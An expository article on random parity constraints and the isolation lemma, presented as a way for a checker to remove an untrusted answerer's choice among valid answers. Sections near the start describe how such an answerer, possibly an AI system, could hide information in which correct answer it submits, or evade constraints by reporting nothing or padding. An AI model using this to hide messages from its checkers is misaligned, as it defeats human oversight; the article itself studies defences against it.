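# Random constraints that leave one valid answer: the isolation lemma and the untrusted answerer

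## Why would a checker want only one valid answer?

The Valiant–Vazirani reduction and the isolation lemma are two results from the 1980s in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Both use randomness to reduce a problem's many valid answers to one. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani added random conditions that an answer must meet. Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani gave random weights to the parts of an answer and kept only the answer with the lowest total weight. Complexity theorists mostly use these results to show that one problem is as hard as another, or to design algorithms.

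A checker who puts a question to an answerer they do not trust, such as an AI system that may have aims of its own, can often test whether the reply is correct. But if many replies would pass the test, the answerer gets to choose which one to submit, and the checker can't tell from the test why it chose that one. Drawing a random condition that only one correct reply can meet seems to remove that choice.

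### Problems with many solutions

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) defines a search problem as a relation, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is a question and y is an answer that fits it. A question may have one fitting answer, many, or none. The search problems of interest here are those in which a proposed answer is quick to test but may take very long to find. A solution, or valid answer, is any string that passes the checker's test.

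The standard case is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The question is a formula built from true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". A solution assigns true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. A computer can test an assignment by putting in the values and working out the formula. It could find a solution by trying every assignment, but n variables have 2^n assignments, and every known method takes exponential time on the worst formulas.

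A small example will serve from here on. There are four items, and the answerer must choose exactly two. A string of four bits records the choice, with a 1 for each chosen item and a 0 for each item left out. Six strings pass:

0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100.

This can be written as a SAT problem. Four clauses require every group of three items to include at least one chosen item, so at least two items must be chosen. Another four require every group of three to include at least one item left out, so at most two can be chosen. The string has length n = 4, and there are N = 6 solutions.

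With larger numbers, N soon becomes unmanageable. Choosing 20 items out of 40 allows about 138 billion solutions, and choosing 50 out of 100 allows about 10^29. Other formulas of the same length contradict themselves and have no solution. Valiant and Vazirani observe in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986) that the number of solutions ranges from zero to exponentially many for every known problem of SAT's kind. They asked whether this range is what makes these problems hard and showed that it isn't, because finding the solution of a formula that has only one is as hard as SAT in general, if the translation from one problem to the other may use random choices.

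NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" is in NP because the assignment is the proof. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Most complexity theorists believe that a "yes" to this question does not always have a short proof. SAT is also NP-complete, which means that any problem in NP can be translated into it, so what holds for SAT tends to hold widely.

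### A correct answer can still be a chosen one

Suppose the four items are possible reviewers for a grant application, and the answerer wants the first two chosen. It submits 1100. The checker counts two 1s and accepts, just as it would have accepted 0011. The answerer's preference doesn't affect whether the answer passes.

An answerer that chooses one of N solutions can convey up to log₂ N bits of its own information to anyone who knows how to read them. With six solutions that is about 2.6 bits, which is hardly worth worrying about. If any 50 items out of 100 make a valid answer, it is about 96 bits, enough to hide a twelve-character message in ordinary computer text inside a fully correct reply. The choice can matter even without a secret message, because some valid plans, programs or committees will suit the answerer better than others.

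The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much freedom an answerer can have on a question people care about. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had one formal statement and no known proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. This is close to the division of labour between checker and answerer, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

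*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the release ran to 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The search for a proof had taken a century and a half, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel accepted the full exported proof in under 28 minutes. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a second Lean proof of the same five theorems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter than the first. The theorem statements are identical in the two versions, and both passed Rubinstein's checks.

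The short proof is a rewriting of the long one, but the two are very different strings, and a checker that tests strings accepts both. The shortened proof also has a readable edition, several times longer than the compact one. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that over the first week volunteers trimmed the original from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million, and that contributors merged more than 6,000 changes in all. Dehaye, who once worked on related mathematics, still does not find the shorter version elegant and has ideas for another reading of the proof. Valid versions can also differ only in wording. If a proof contains 40 places where either of two wordings would do, independently of one another, it has 2^40 valid versions, about a trillion, and the author can encode 40 bits in the choice among them.

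The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the original proof on four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem it proves matches that statement, and several proof checkers accept the proof as valid. All four concern correctness, so a different text that met them would have earned the same certificate. None of them concerns why the checkers received this text. There is no sign that anybody made an improper choice in this case, but the certificate would read the same if somebody had.

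People who check such proofs already guard against malicious code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes how its author put 13 million lines of AI-generated code, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into a sandbox before compiling it, because such code could in theory delete files. For the Riemann proof, the checkers worked from an inert export that malicious code in the sources could not reach. These measures protect the computer that does the checking, but not the people who later read or use the answer, who could still be affected by which valid proof the answerer chose. The 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* described a hypothetical valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a threat encoded in it, and proposed a remedy based on random constraints that its author soon withdrew.

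A badly posed question is a separate problem that random constraints don't solve. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. In such cases, a reply can pass the test without answering the question the checker meant to ask.

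### Why not a fixed rule?

A rule could name one solution in advance, such as the first in dictionary order, but the checker may be unable to verify that the answerer followed it. In the example, the first of the six strings is 0011, which anyone can confirm by looking at the list. With a formula of a hundred variables, the checker has no such list. It can confirm that the submitted string is a solution, but it must also be sure that no earlier string is one. That is a coNP claim, which may have no short proof. An answerer can therefore submit the second solution, or the millionth, and claim that it is the first.

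Goldwasser and colleagues study this difficulty using interactive proofs, in which a powerful, untrusted prover exchanges messages with a fast verifier. At the end, the verifier should output one particular solution, called canonical, or nothing. A dishonest prover may make the exchange fail, but it must have only a small probability of getting the verifier to output a different solution. They achieve this for some problems. For example, given two networks that are identical except for the names of their nodes, a prover can show in a fixed number of rounds that a particular way of matching up the nodes comes first in order. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) extends this work to protocols in which the verifier confirms the canonical solution in much less time than the best known algorithms need to find one.

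SAT is unlikely to have such a proof with a fixed number of rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if any NP-complete problem had one, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is a series of ever larger complexity classes built on top of NP, and most theorists expect that it does not collapse. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, there is a proof that a solution comes first, but the honest prover needs far more computing power than solving the formula seems to take. So a fixed rule removes the choice in principle, but the checker of a hard problem has no practical way to enforce it.

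### A random extra condition

A random condition is much easier to enforce because the checker only has to test it on the one string it receives. The simplest conditions use arithmetic modulo 2, which keeps only the remainder after division by two, so 1 + 1 = 0 and a sum of bits is 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. A parity constraint requires the sum of a random subset of the answer's bits to be even, or requires it to be odd.

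In the running example, suppose the checker draws two such constraints: the first two bits must have an even sum, and the first bit alone must be even, so it must be 0. The first constraint leaves 0011 and 1100, and the second removes 1100. The answerer that would have chosen the first two reviewers can now submit only 0011 or nothing. A solution that also meets the random constraints is called a survivor, and isolation is the event that exactly one solution survives.

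A different random draw could have left no solution, or more than one. Suppose the checker had required an even sum for bits one and two and for bits one and three. The first three bits would then all have to be equal, which is impossible in a four-bit string with exactly two 1s. If the checker had instead required an odd sum for bits one and two and a 1 in the first place, both 1001 and 1010 would have survived, and the answerer could still have chosen either.

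Parity constraints are one way of building a hash function, a rule that turns a long string into a short one. Here the checker draws the rule at random from a large family, so nobody can tell beforehand which strings will share a short value. Oded Goldreich's textbook chapter *Randomness and Counting* calls the result a random sieve. A solution passes only if its short value is all zeros, and the longer the short value, the fewer solutions pass. If there are N solutions, the checker should let each one pass with a chance of about one in N to aim for a single survivor, but it usually does not know N. For example, nobody knows how many proofs of the Riemann hypothesis there are below a given length.

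The protection that randomness gives depends on who draws the constraint and when. An answerer that could choose the constraint could also choose which answer survives. One tool for preventing this is a commitment, a message that fixes a value now and reveals it later. Until the value is revealed, the sender cannot change it and the receiver cannot read it, roughly as if it were in a sealed envelope on the table.

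Whether random constraints are useful against an untrusted answerer depends on whether they remove its choice of what to return and how often they leave no usable answer. The answerer still has a choice when two solutions survive and only it knows this. Even when only one survives, the answerer can report that it found nothing, and a format that allows padding can let it write the same answer in many ways. Adding conditions to eliminate the last rival solution also raises the chance of eliminating every solution. If the answerer then returns nothing, the checker cannot tell from that alone whether the random draw or the answerer was responsible.

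## How do random parity constraints leave one solution?

The Valiant–Vazirani reduction adds random parity constraints to a formula until about one solution remains. A given solution satisfies a random parity constraint with probability one half, so each constraint halves the number of solutions on average. Reducing N solutions to about one therefore takes about log₂ N constraints, or about 37 for the 138 billion ways of choosing 20 items out of 40. Nobody has to find or count the solutions first, and the constraints don't depend on what the formula represents.

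The reduction takes a formula on n variables and works as follows:

1. Pick a number of constraints, m.
2. For each constraint, toss a coin for every variable to decide whether it belongs to the subset. Toss one more coin to decide whether the subset's sum must be even or odd.
3. Join the m constraints to the formula with "and".

Any assignment that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies the original one. So if the original has no solution, neither does the longer one, whatever the coin flips. The hard part is showing that a formula with many solutions has a fair chance of being left with exactly one.

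### The six-solution example

In the earlier example of choosing two items out of four, the answer has bits x1, x2, x3 and x4, and the six solutions are the strings with exactly two 1s. All sums are modulo 2.

Suppose the first constraint is x1 + x3 = 0, which means that the first and third bits must be equal. Only 0101 and 1010 satisfy it. If the second constraint is x2 = 1, whose subset contains just one bit, only 0101 remains. But if the first constraint had been x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 = 1, it would have removed all six solutions, because each has two 1s and therefore an even sum.

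Each constraint requires the sum of one of the 16 subsets of the four bits to be even or odd, so there are 32 equally likely constraints. Sixteen of them leave three of the six solutions, six leave two, six leave four, two leave all six, and two leave none. The average is three, half the original number.

### Pairwise independence

An average of one survivor is not enough to isolate a solution. A constraint that kept all six solutions one time in six, and none the rest of the time, would also average one survivor, but it would never leave exactly one. The constraint must not make all the solutions survive or fail together.

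We could guarantee this by drawing a completely random function from n-bit strings to m-bit values and keeping the strings it maps to all zeros. But Bun (2023) points out in *Lecture Notes 18* that writing down such a function takes m × 2^n bits, and that almost all such functions have no description that is much shorter. This is impractical for a 100-bit answer, so the reduction uses a weaker kind of randomness that takes far fewer bits to describe.

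A family of hash functions from n-bit strings to m-bit values is pairwise independent if, for any two different strings x and y and any values a and b, a function h drawn at random from the family has probability exactly 1/2^(2m) of giving both h(x) = a and h(y) = b. Each string is then equally likely to get any value, and knowing one string's value doesn't help predict the value of any other single string.

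Random parity constraints have this property. Two different strings, x and y, must differ at some position j. For a single constraint, a coin toss decides whether bit j belongs to the subset, and changing that toss changes the parity of the subset's sum for exactly one of the two strings. The two sums therefore have the same parity half the time. The last coin toss decides whether the constraint requires an even or odd sum, so x is equally likely to pass or fail whether or not the parities match. Each of the four outcomes (both pass, both fail, only x passes, only y passes) thus has probability 1/4. With m constraints drawn separately, x passes them all with probability 1/2^m, and x and y both pass them all with probability 1/4^m, the same as if their results were independent.

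The independence doesn't extend to larger groups. In the example, 0011, 1100, 0101 and 1010 add up to 0000, position by position, modulo 2. If any three of them satisfy a parity constraint, the fourth does too. The proof still works because it only compares two solutions at a time.

The theorem still holds without the coin flip that chooses between even and odd. *Valiant-Vazirani Theorem* (Posov, 2006) proves it using only constraints that require an even sum. However, the string of all zeros has an even sum on every subset, so it satisfies every constraint. This is harmless when the aim is to show that a problem is hard, but an untrusted answerer who preferred the all-zeros solution could always submit it, however many constraints the checker drew.

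### How likely is exactly one survivor?

Let p = 1/2^m be the chance that a given solution survives m constraints. By pairwise independence, a solution x and any particular other solution both survive with chance p². The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so x survives together with at least one of the N − 1 other solutions with chance at most (N − 1)p². Since x survives with chance p, it is the only survivor with chance at least p − (N − 1)p².

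Two different solutions can't both be the only survivor, so these chances add up over all N solutions:

Pr(exactly one survivor) ≥ Np(1 − (N − 1)p).

Here Np is the average number of survivors. If it is far below one, usually nothing survives and the bound is small. If it is more than slightly above one, the bracket is negative and the bound is useless.

In *Notes for Lecture 5*, Trevisan (2008) draws k + 2 constraints, where k is the whole number for which 2^k ≤ N < 2^(k+1). This makes p = 1/2^(k+2), so Np is at least 2^k/2^(k+2) = 1/4. Also, (N − 1)p is less than 2^(k+1)/2^(k+2) = 1/2, so 1 − (N − 1)p is more than 1/2. The isolation probability is therefore greater than 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, whatever the solutions are and however many there are.

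The two extra constraints keep the average number of surviving solutions between a quarter and a half. With only k constraints, the average would be between one and two, where the bound is essentially useless.

The 1/8 bound is lower than necessary because it combines two worst cases that can't happen together. When Np is at its lowest, 1/4, the bracket is at least 3/4 rather than 1/2. Ben Daniel (2026) uses this in *Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* to get 3/16. For choosing 20 items out of 40, k is 37, so the rule gives 39 constraints and a bound of 0.19.

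In the six-solution example N lies between 4 and 8, so k = 2 and the rule gives four constraints. With p = 1/16, the bound is 6/16 × (1 − 5/16), or about 0.26. Three constraints do slightly better, with 6/8 × (1 − 5/8), or about 0.28. The example is also small enough to count every possible draw and get the exact chances:

| Constraints | No survivor | Exactly one | Two or more | Bound for exactly one |
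|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 28% | 52% | none |
| 3 | 45% | 37% | 18% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 68% | 27% | 5% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 83% | 16% | 1% | 0.16 |

For a checker who wants to leave the answerer no choice, the "two or more" column matters as much as "exactly one". When any solutions survive three constraints, only one survives in about two-thirds of cases. When any survive five, only one survives in more than 90% of cases, but 83% of all draws with five constraints give the checker no usable answer.

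The same argument also shows that, with k + 2 constraints, no solution is more than twice as likely as any other to be the only survivor. Each solution's chance of being the only survivor is at most p, its chance of surviving at all, and more than p/2. In the six-solution example, all six are equally likely by symmetry, so an answerer that prefers 1100 will find it the only survivor in just one in six of the draws that leave a single solution.

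### When the number of solutions is unknown

This depends on choosing m roughly right for N, which the checker seldom knows. Suppose N is 138 billion. With 20 constraints, about 131,000 solutions survive on average, so the answerer can still choose among many. With 60 constraints, the chance that any solution survives is below one in eight million. Counting the solutions first doesn't help, because that is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

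The usual remedy is to guess m, which Bun's version draws at random from the numbers 2 to n + 1. Whatever N is, at least one of these n numbers makes the average number of survivors between a quarter and a half. The draw picks such a number with probability at least 1/n, and isolation then follows with probability at least 1/8. The overall probability of isolation is therefore at least 1/(8n), which is 1 in 320 for a 40-bit answer and 1 in 800 for a 100-bit one.

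On small problems, the guaranteed chance of leaving exactly one solution is much lower than the actual chance. In the six-solution example the guarantee is only 1/32, but m is one of 2, 3, 4 or 5, and averaging the "exactly one" column gives 27%. With longer answers, most guesses of m are far too high or too low, so the actual chance does fall. *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, by Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, shows that a broad class of methods that choose their constraints without looking at the formula can't achieve a chance better than order 1/n.

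An algorithm that only has to decide whether a solution exists can avoid the loss by trying every m. Ben Daniel's version draws one list of n + 1 constraints and builds a series of formulas from it. The first formula adds the first constraint, the second adds the first two, and so on. With probability at least 3/16, one of these formulas has exactly one solution. *Quantum algorithm for Valiant-Vazirani reduction* (2026) likewise tries every number of constraints from 0 to n + 3.

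This doesn't help a checker that hands the whole series to an untrusted answerer, because the formulas with few constraints still have many solutions, and the answerer could take its reply from one of those formulas. The checker has to settle on one m for each question, so it can't avoid the factor of n as the algorithm does.

Posov also describes a method that uses remainders instead of parity constraints. It reads the answer as a binary number, draws a divisor and a remainder at random from a suitable range, and requires the answer to leave that remainder when divided by that divisor. The proof relies on random numbers being prime often enough and on only a few primes giving two different answers the same remainder. The method is guaranteed to isolate one answer with a probability of only 1/(32n⁴ + 32n³). For n = 4 that is 1 in 10,240, compared with 1 in 32 for parity constraints.

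### Writing a parity constraint as short clauses

The checker can test a parity constraint by adding up bits, but the answerer has to search for a string that satisfies the formula and all the constraints. If it uses a SAT solver, the constraint has to be part of the formula. The theorem also requires this, because it turns one SAT problem into another.

SAT solvers usually take their input in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a set of variables or negated variables joined by "or". A short parity constraint such as x1 + x3 = 0 takes only two clauses, "x1 or not x3" and "x3 or not x1". But without extra variables, each combination of values that violates the constraint needs its own clause to rule it out, and half of all combinations violate it. A constraint on four variables therefore takes 8 clauses. A random subset of 100 variables contains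 about 50 of them, and a constraint on 50 variables would take 2^49 clauses, or about 563 trillion.

Helper variables solve the problem by keeping a running total. Posov works through the constraint that an even number of x1, x2 and x4 are true. The first helper variable, y0, is true. The next, y1, equals y0 if x1 is false and takes the opposite value if x1 is true. y2 depends on y1 and x2 in the same way. y3 equals y2 because x3 isn't in the subset. y4 depends on y3 and x4, and the last clause requires y4 to be true. The value flips once for each true variable in the subset, so y4 is true only if the number of those variables is even.

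The string 0101 passes because the value flips at x2 and again at x4, ending up true. The string 0011 fails because the value flips only at x4, ending up false. To require an odd sum, we would change the last clause so that y4 must be false.

Each flipping step involves only three variables. Four of the eight ways to set them break the flipping rule, and a separate clause rules out each one. A constraint on 50 variables now takes about 200 clauses of at most three variables each. For choosing 50 items out of 100, the rule for the number of constraints gives 98, which adds fewer than 20,000 clauses in a typical draw. That is a modest size for a formula, though size alone doesn't show how hard it is to solve.

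The values of the original variables determine the running totals held in the helper variables, so the longer formula has exactly as many solutions as there are survivors. If the encoding left some helper variables free, a single survivor would appear as several solutions and the reduction would fail.

### What the theorem says

In 1986, Valiant and Vazirani set out to answer whether SAT is hard because the number of solutions varies so much. If so, a formula known to have at most one solution should be easier. This guarantee is called a promise, and an algorithm that relies on it only has to be right when it holds. The algorithm may do anything on a formula with two or more solutions.

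By the theorem, if a polynomial-time algorithm existed for formulas with at most one solution, then NP would equal RP. RP, for randomized polynomial time, contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm that uses random numbers can answer without ever giving a wrong "yes". When the right answer is "yes", the algorithm outputs "yes" at least half the time, and repeating it makes a wrong "no" as unlikely as one likes.

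Trevisan's proof turns the supposed algorithm into one for SAT in general. Given any formula on n variables, the new algorithm builds n + 1 longer formulas, one for each k from 0 to n, by adding k + 2 random parity constraints to the original. It runs the supposed algorithm on all of them and outputs "yes" if it finds a satisfying assignment for at least one.

- If the original formula has no solution, none of the longer ones does, so the answer is always "no".
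- If it has solutions, one of the values of k is the right one. With a chance of at least 1/8, the formula for that k has exactly one solution, and the supposed algorithm must find it.

Six independent rounds bring the chance of success above one half, because (7/8)^6 is about 0.45. With Ben Daniel's 3/16, four rounds are enough.

The supposed algorithm may behave unpredictably on any longer formula that still has several solutions, but this can't cause a wrong "yes". An assignment is accepted only after it passes a test, and passing shows that the original formula has a solution. The algorithm could also run forever on such a formula, so it is stopped after the time it would need if the promise held.

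Since SAT is NP-complete, a randomized algorithm for it would put every problem in NP into RP. Most complexity theorists don't believe that NP equals RP, so they take the theorem as evidence that formulas with a single solution are hard too. Nobody has proved that NP and RP differ. A proof would also show that NP differs from P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without randomness. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Valiant conjectured in the 1970s.

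The theorem gives NP = RP rather than P = NP because the reduction relies on random draws. Beigel, Buhrman and Fortnow, in *NP Might Not Be As Easy As Detecting Unique Solutions*, show that this gap would be hard to close. They construct an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers certain questions for any algorithm. With this oracle, formulas with at most one solution become easy to solve, yet P still differs from NP. Valiant and Vazirani's argument, like most of its kind, still works when an oracle is present. A proof that easy unique solutions imply P = NP would have to use some method that fails when an oracle is present.

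*NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* also concludes that computing whether a formula has an odd or even number of solutions is NP-hard under randomized reductions, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast randomized method for everything in NP. One is odd and zero is even, so a fast method for computing the parity could tell a formula with one solution from a formula with none. The theorem is also relevant to cryptography, where a coded message should normally have just one correct decoding. Cryptographers therefore need problems whose solution is unique but hard to find, and the theorem strengthens the case that such problems exist. However, it only concerns the hardest formulas, and a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key.

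Later work mainly uses the reduction as a first step toward other results. *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding* (2026), for example, applies it before turning circuits into problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The best-known use is Toda's theorem of 1991, which says that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it could get the number of solutions to any formula. The proof takes a statement built from layers of "there is" and "for all", and uses random parity constraints to replace each layer with a statement that some number of solutions is odd.

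In practice, the resulting formulas are enormous. Fried and Yaron (2025), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Toda's Theorem*, calculate that a formula with three layers, fifteen variables and twenty clauses would grow to more than three hundred million clauses, partly because the low isolation probability forces the method to repeat each step many times. They reduce the repetition by using different random constraints, which leave an odd number of solutions with probability close to one half, however long the answer is. This is enough for Toda's theorem, where three solutions work as well as one. It isn't enough for a checker who wants to remove the answerer's choice, because the answerer could still choose among the three.

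## How do random weights single out one solution?

Parity constraints work well only if the checker draws roughly the right number of them, and that number depends on how many solutions there are. The isolation lemma, which Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani published in 1987, works without an estimate of how many solutions there are. Each element of the problem gets a random weight, a whole number from 1 to some limit d. A solution's weight is the sum of its elements' weights, and the aim is for one solution to be lighter than all the others.

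In the running example, the elements are the four items and each solution is a pair of them. If the items weigh 3, 7, 2 and 5, items 1 and 3 are the lightest pair. If item 4 weighs 3 instead of 5, items 3 and 4 are just as light, so the weights do not isolate a solution.

| Solution | Items | Total with weights 3, 7, 2, 5 | Total with weights 3, 7, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 |
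| 1010 | 1 and 3 | **5** | **5** |
| 1001 | 1 and 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 0110 | 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 0101 | 2 and 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 0011 | 3 and 4 | 7 | **5** |

The lemma applies to n elements and any collection of sets of those elements, as long as the collection isn't empty. Draw each element's weight independently, with every whole number from 1 to d equally likely. Then the probability that exactly one set has the lowest total is at least

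1 − n/d.

This is 1/2 if d = 2n, and 99% if d = 100n, regardless of the number of solutions. For example, there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 items out of 40. If all of them are solutions and d = 80, each has a total weight between 20 and 1,600, so there are at most 1,581 different totals, with an average of at least 87 million solutions per total. The lemma allows for these ties because it only guarantees that there probably isn't one for the lowest total.

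### Why ties for the lightest are rare

*Isolation Lemma and Polynomial Based Constructions* (Rao, 2011) gives a short proof that treats one element at a time. With the weights of all elements except x fixed, let A be the lowest total weight among the sets that leave x out. Let B be the lowest total among the sets that include x, excluding x's own weight. The threshold for x is A − B.

Every lightest set includes x if x weighs less than the threshold A − B, and none does if x weighs more. One lightest set can include x while another leaves it out only if x weighs exactly A − B.

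In the example, the items other than item 4 weigh 3, 7 and 2. The lightest pair without item 4 weighs 5, so A = 5. The lightest partner for item 4 weighs 2, so B = 2 and the threshold is 3. If item 4 weighs 1 or 2, the lightest pair includes it, and if it weighs 4 or more, the pair doesn't. A weight of 3 gives the tie in the last column of the table.

The threshold for x depends only on the other weights, so the weight drawn for x equals it with probability at most 1/d. (If every set includes x, or none does, x has no threshold and can't cause a tie.) If two different sets tie for the lightest, some element belongs to one but not the other, and that element must weigh exactly its threshold. Since there are n elements, the probability of a tie is at most n/d.

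The proof for parity constraints added up the chances of pairs of solutions surviving together, so the number of solutions mattered. With random weights, exponentially many pairs could tie, but any tie for the lightest solution requires at least one of only n coincidences.

### Sharper bounds

The original bound is useless when d is no larger than n. Noam Ta-Shma (2015), in *A simple proof of the Isolation Lemma*, written at a high school in Tel Aviv, gives a different proof with a better bound:

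(1 − 1/d)^n.

There are (d − 1)^n ways to choose weights that are all at least 2. For each choice, we can pick one of the lightest sets and reduce the weight of each of its elements by 1. This makes it the only lightest set, as long as no set contains another. If the chosen set has s elements, its total falls by s. Any other set loses 1 for each element it shares with the chosen set, and it shares fewer than s.

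With weights 3, 7, 2 and 3, for example, we could pick items 1 and 3 and reduce the weights to 2, 7, 1 and 3. Items 1 and 3 now weigh 3 together, and the next lightest pair weighs 4. The step is reversible, because we can find the single lightest set under the new weights and add 1 back to the weight of each of its items. Different starting weights therefore lead to different isolating weights, so at least (d − 1)^n of the d^n possible draws are isolating. Jukna (2015) notes in *New proof of the Isolation Lemma* that this bound is never worse than the original, by Bernoulli's inequality, and proves the same result for the heaviest set.

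We can assume without loss of generality that no set in the collection contains another. All weights are positive, so a set that contains another is always heavier and can't be among the lightest, which means we can drop it from the collection.

Faber and Harris (2016), in *Tight bounds and conjectures for the isolation lemma*, improved the bound further and conjectured which collection is the worst. Their candidate was the collection of n single-element sets, which corresponds to choosing exactly one item out of n. The weights isolate a solution to that problem only if the smallest weight occurs once. If the smallest weight is i, there are n choices for the item that has it, and each of the other n − 1 items must have one of the d − i larger weights. Adding up the possibilities for every i and dividing by d^n gives the probability of isolation:

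n × (0^(n−1) + 1^(n−1) + … + (d−1)^(n−1)) / d^n.

Faber and Harris proved in July 2026, in *The singleton hypergraph is extremal for the Isolation Lemma*, that no collection does worse than the one made of single-element sets. Their proof refines Ta-Shma's step. To break a tie, it is enough to choose some elements that no other tied set contains in full and reduce their weights. With weights 3, 7, 2 and 3, items 1 and 3 tie with items 3 and 4 as the lightest pair. Reducing only item 1, from 3 to 2, makes items 1 and 3 the only lightest pair.

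This gives several ways to turn one set of weights into isolating ones, and the proof uses a system of credits to count the isolating weightings. Exactly one element has weight 1 in n(d − 1)^(n−1) weightings. Each of these gives at least one unit of credit in total to isolating weightings whose smallest weight is 1, and none of those receives more than one unit, so there must be at least n(d − 1)^(n−1) of them. The same argument covers isolating weightings whose smallest weight is 2, 3 and so on. The 2016 attempt also linked weightings, but in the new proof a weighting's credit can be split into unequal fractions, an idea that Faber and Harris say ChatGPT helped them discover.

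The table below compares the three bounds for four elements. Its last column gives the exact chance for the six-solution example, found by counting every possible draw.

| d | 1 − n/d | (1 − 1/d)^n | Tight bound | Six-solution example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 | none | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

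When d is large, the worst-case chance of a tie is about n/(2d), half the original lemma's upper bound. Faber and Harris point out that most algorithms don't need this precision, because their designers can choose a larger d.

### Finding a perfect matching

Mulmuley and his co-authors wanted the lemma for an algorithm that finds perfect matchings. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. A perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once, like dividing a group into pairs when only some people can work together. Ordinary algorithms find one quickly, but dividing the search among many processors working at once is harder. As Svensson and Tarnawski explain in *The Matching Problem in General Graphs is in Quasi-NC* (2017), a graph may have a huge number of perfect matchings, and the processors must all look for the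 same one.

The running example shows why the processors need a unique target. Four processors know that the lowest total is 5, and each checks whether a solution with that total exists without its own item. With weights 3, 7, 2 and 5, the answer is "no" for items 1 and 3 and "yes" for items 2 and 4. A "no" means that the lightest solution needs the item, so that solution consists of items 1 and 3. With weights 3, 7, 2 and 3, two solutions tie. The processor for item 1 finds the solution with items 3 and 4, and the processor for item 4 finds the one with items 1 and 3, so only item 3 gets a "no", and item 3 alone isn't a solution.

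For perfect matchings, the processors can do all of this with one matrix. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each of the graph's m edges a random weight from 1 to 2m. With probability at least 1/2, there is a unique lightest perfect matching, if there is one at all.
2. Build a table of numbers with one row and one column for each vertex. If an edge of weight w joins vertices i and j, with i < j, put 2^w in row i, column j, and −2^w in row j, column i. All other entries are 0.
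3. Compute the determinant of this matrix, a single number that combines all of its entries. If the lightest perfect matching is unique and has weight W, then 2^(2W) is the highest power of 2 that divides the determinant.
4. For each edge, multiply its entry by the determinant of the matrix that is left after deleting that entry's row and column. Divide the result by 2^(2W). The edge belongs to the lightest matching exactly when the answer is odd.

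Inverting the matrix gives all the smaller determinants in step 4 at once, so the inversion is the only part that takes much computation. Chinmay and Sachdev's lecture slides, *Mulmuley, Vazirani, Vazirani*, give the running time for a graph with n vertices as about log² n steps on about n^3.5 × m processors.

Take a square with vertices 1 to 4 and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–4. It has two perfect matchings: 1–2 with 3–4, and 1–3 with 2–4. If these weigh a and b, the determinant is

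(2^a − 2^b)² = 2^(2a) − 2 × 2^(a+b) + 2^(2b).

Suppose edges 1–2 and 3–4 weigh 1 and 2, and edges 1–3 and 2–4 weigh 2 and 3. Then a = 3 and b = 5, and the determinant is 64 − 512 + 1,024 = 576. The 64 comes from the lighter matching, and the other two terms can't cancel it because they are multiples of 128. Ignoring signs, step 4 gives 3 for edges 1–2 and 3–4 and 12 for the other two edges. The edges with odd results form the lighter matching.

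But if both matchings weigh 3, the determinant is (8 − 8)² = 0, just as it would be for a graph with no perfect matching. This can't happen when the lightest matching is unique. Svensson and Tarnawski explain that in any graph, a unique lightest matching of weight W contributes 2^(2W), with a plus or minus sign, and every other remaining term is a multiple of 2^(2W+1). The other terms therefore can't cancel it, however many there are.

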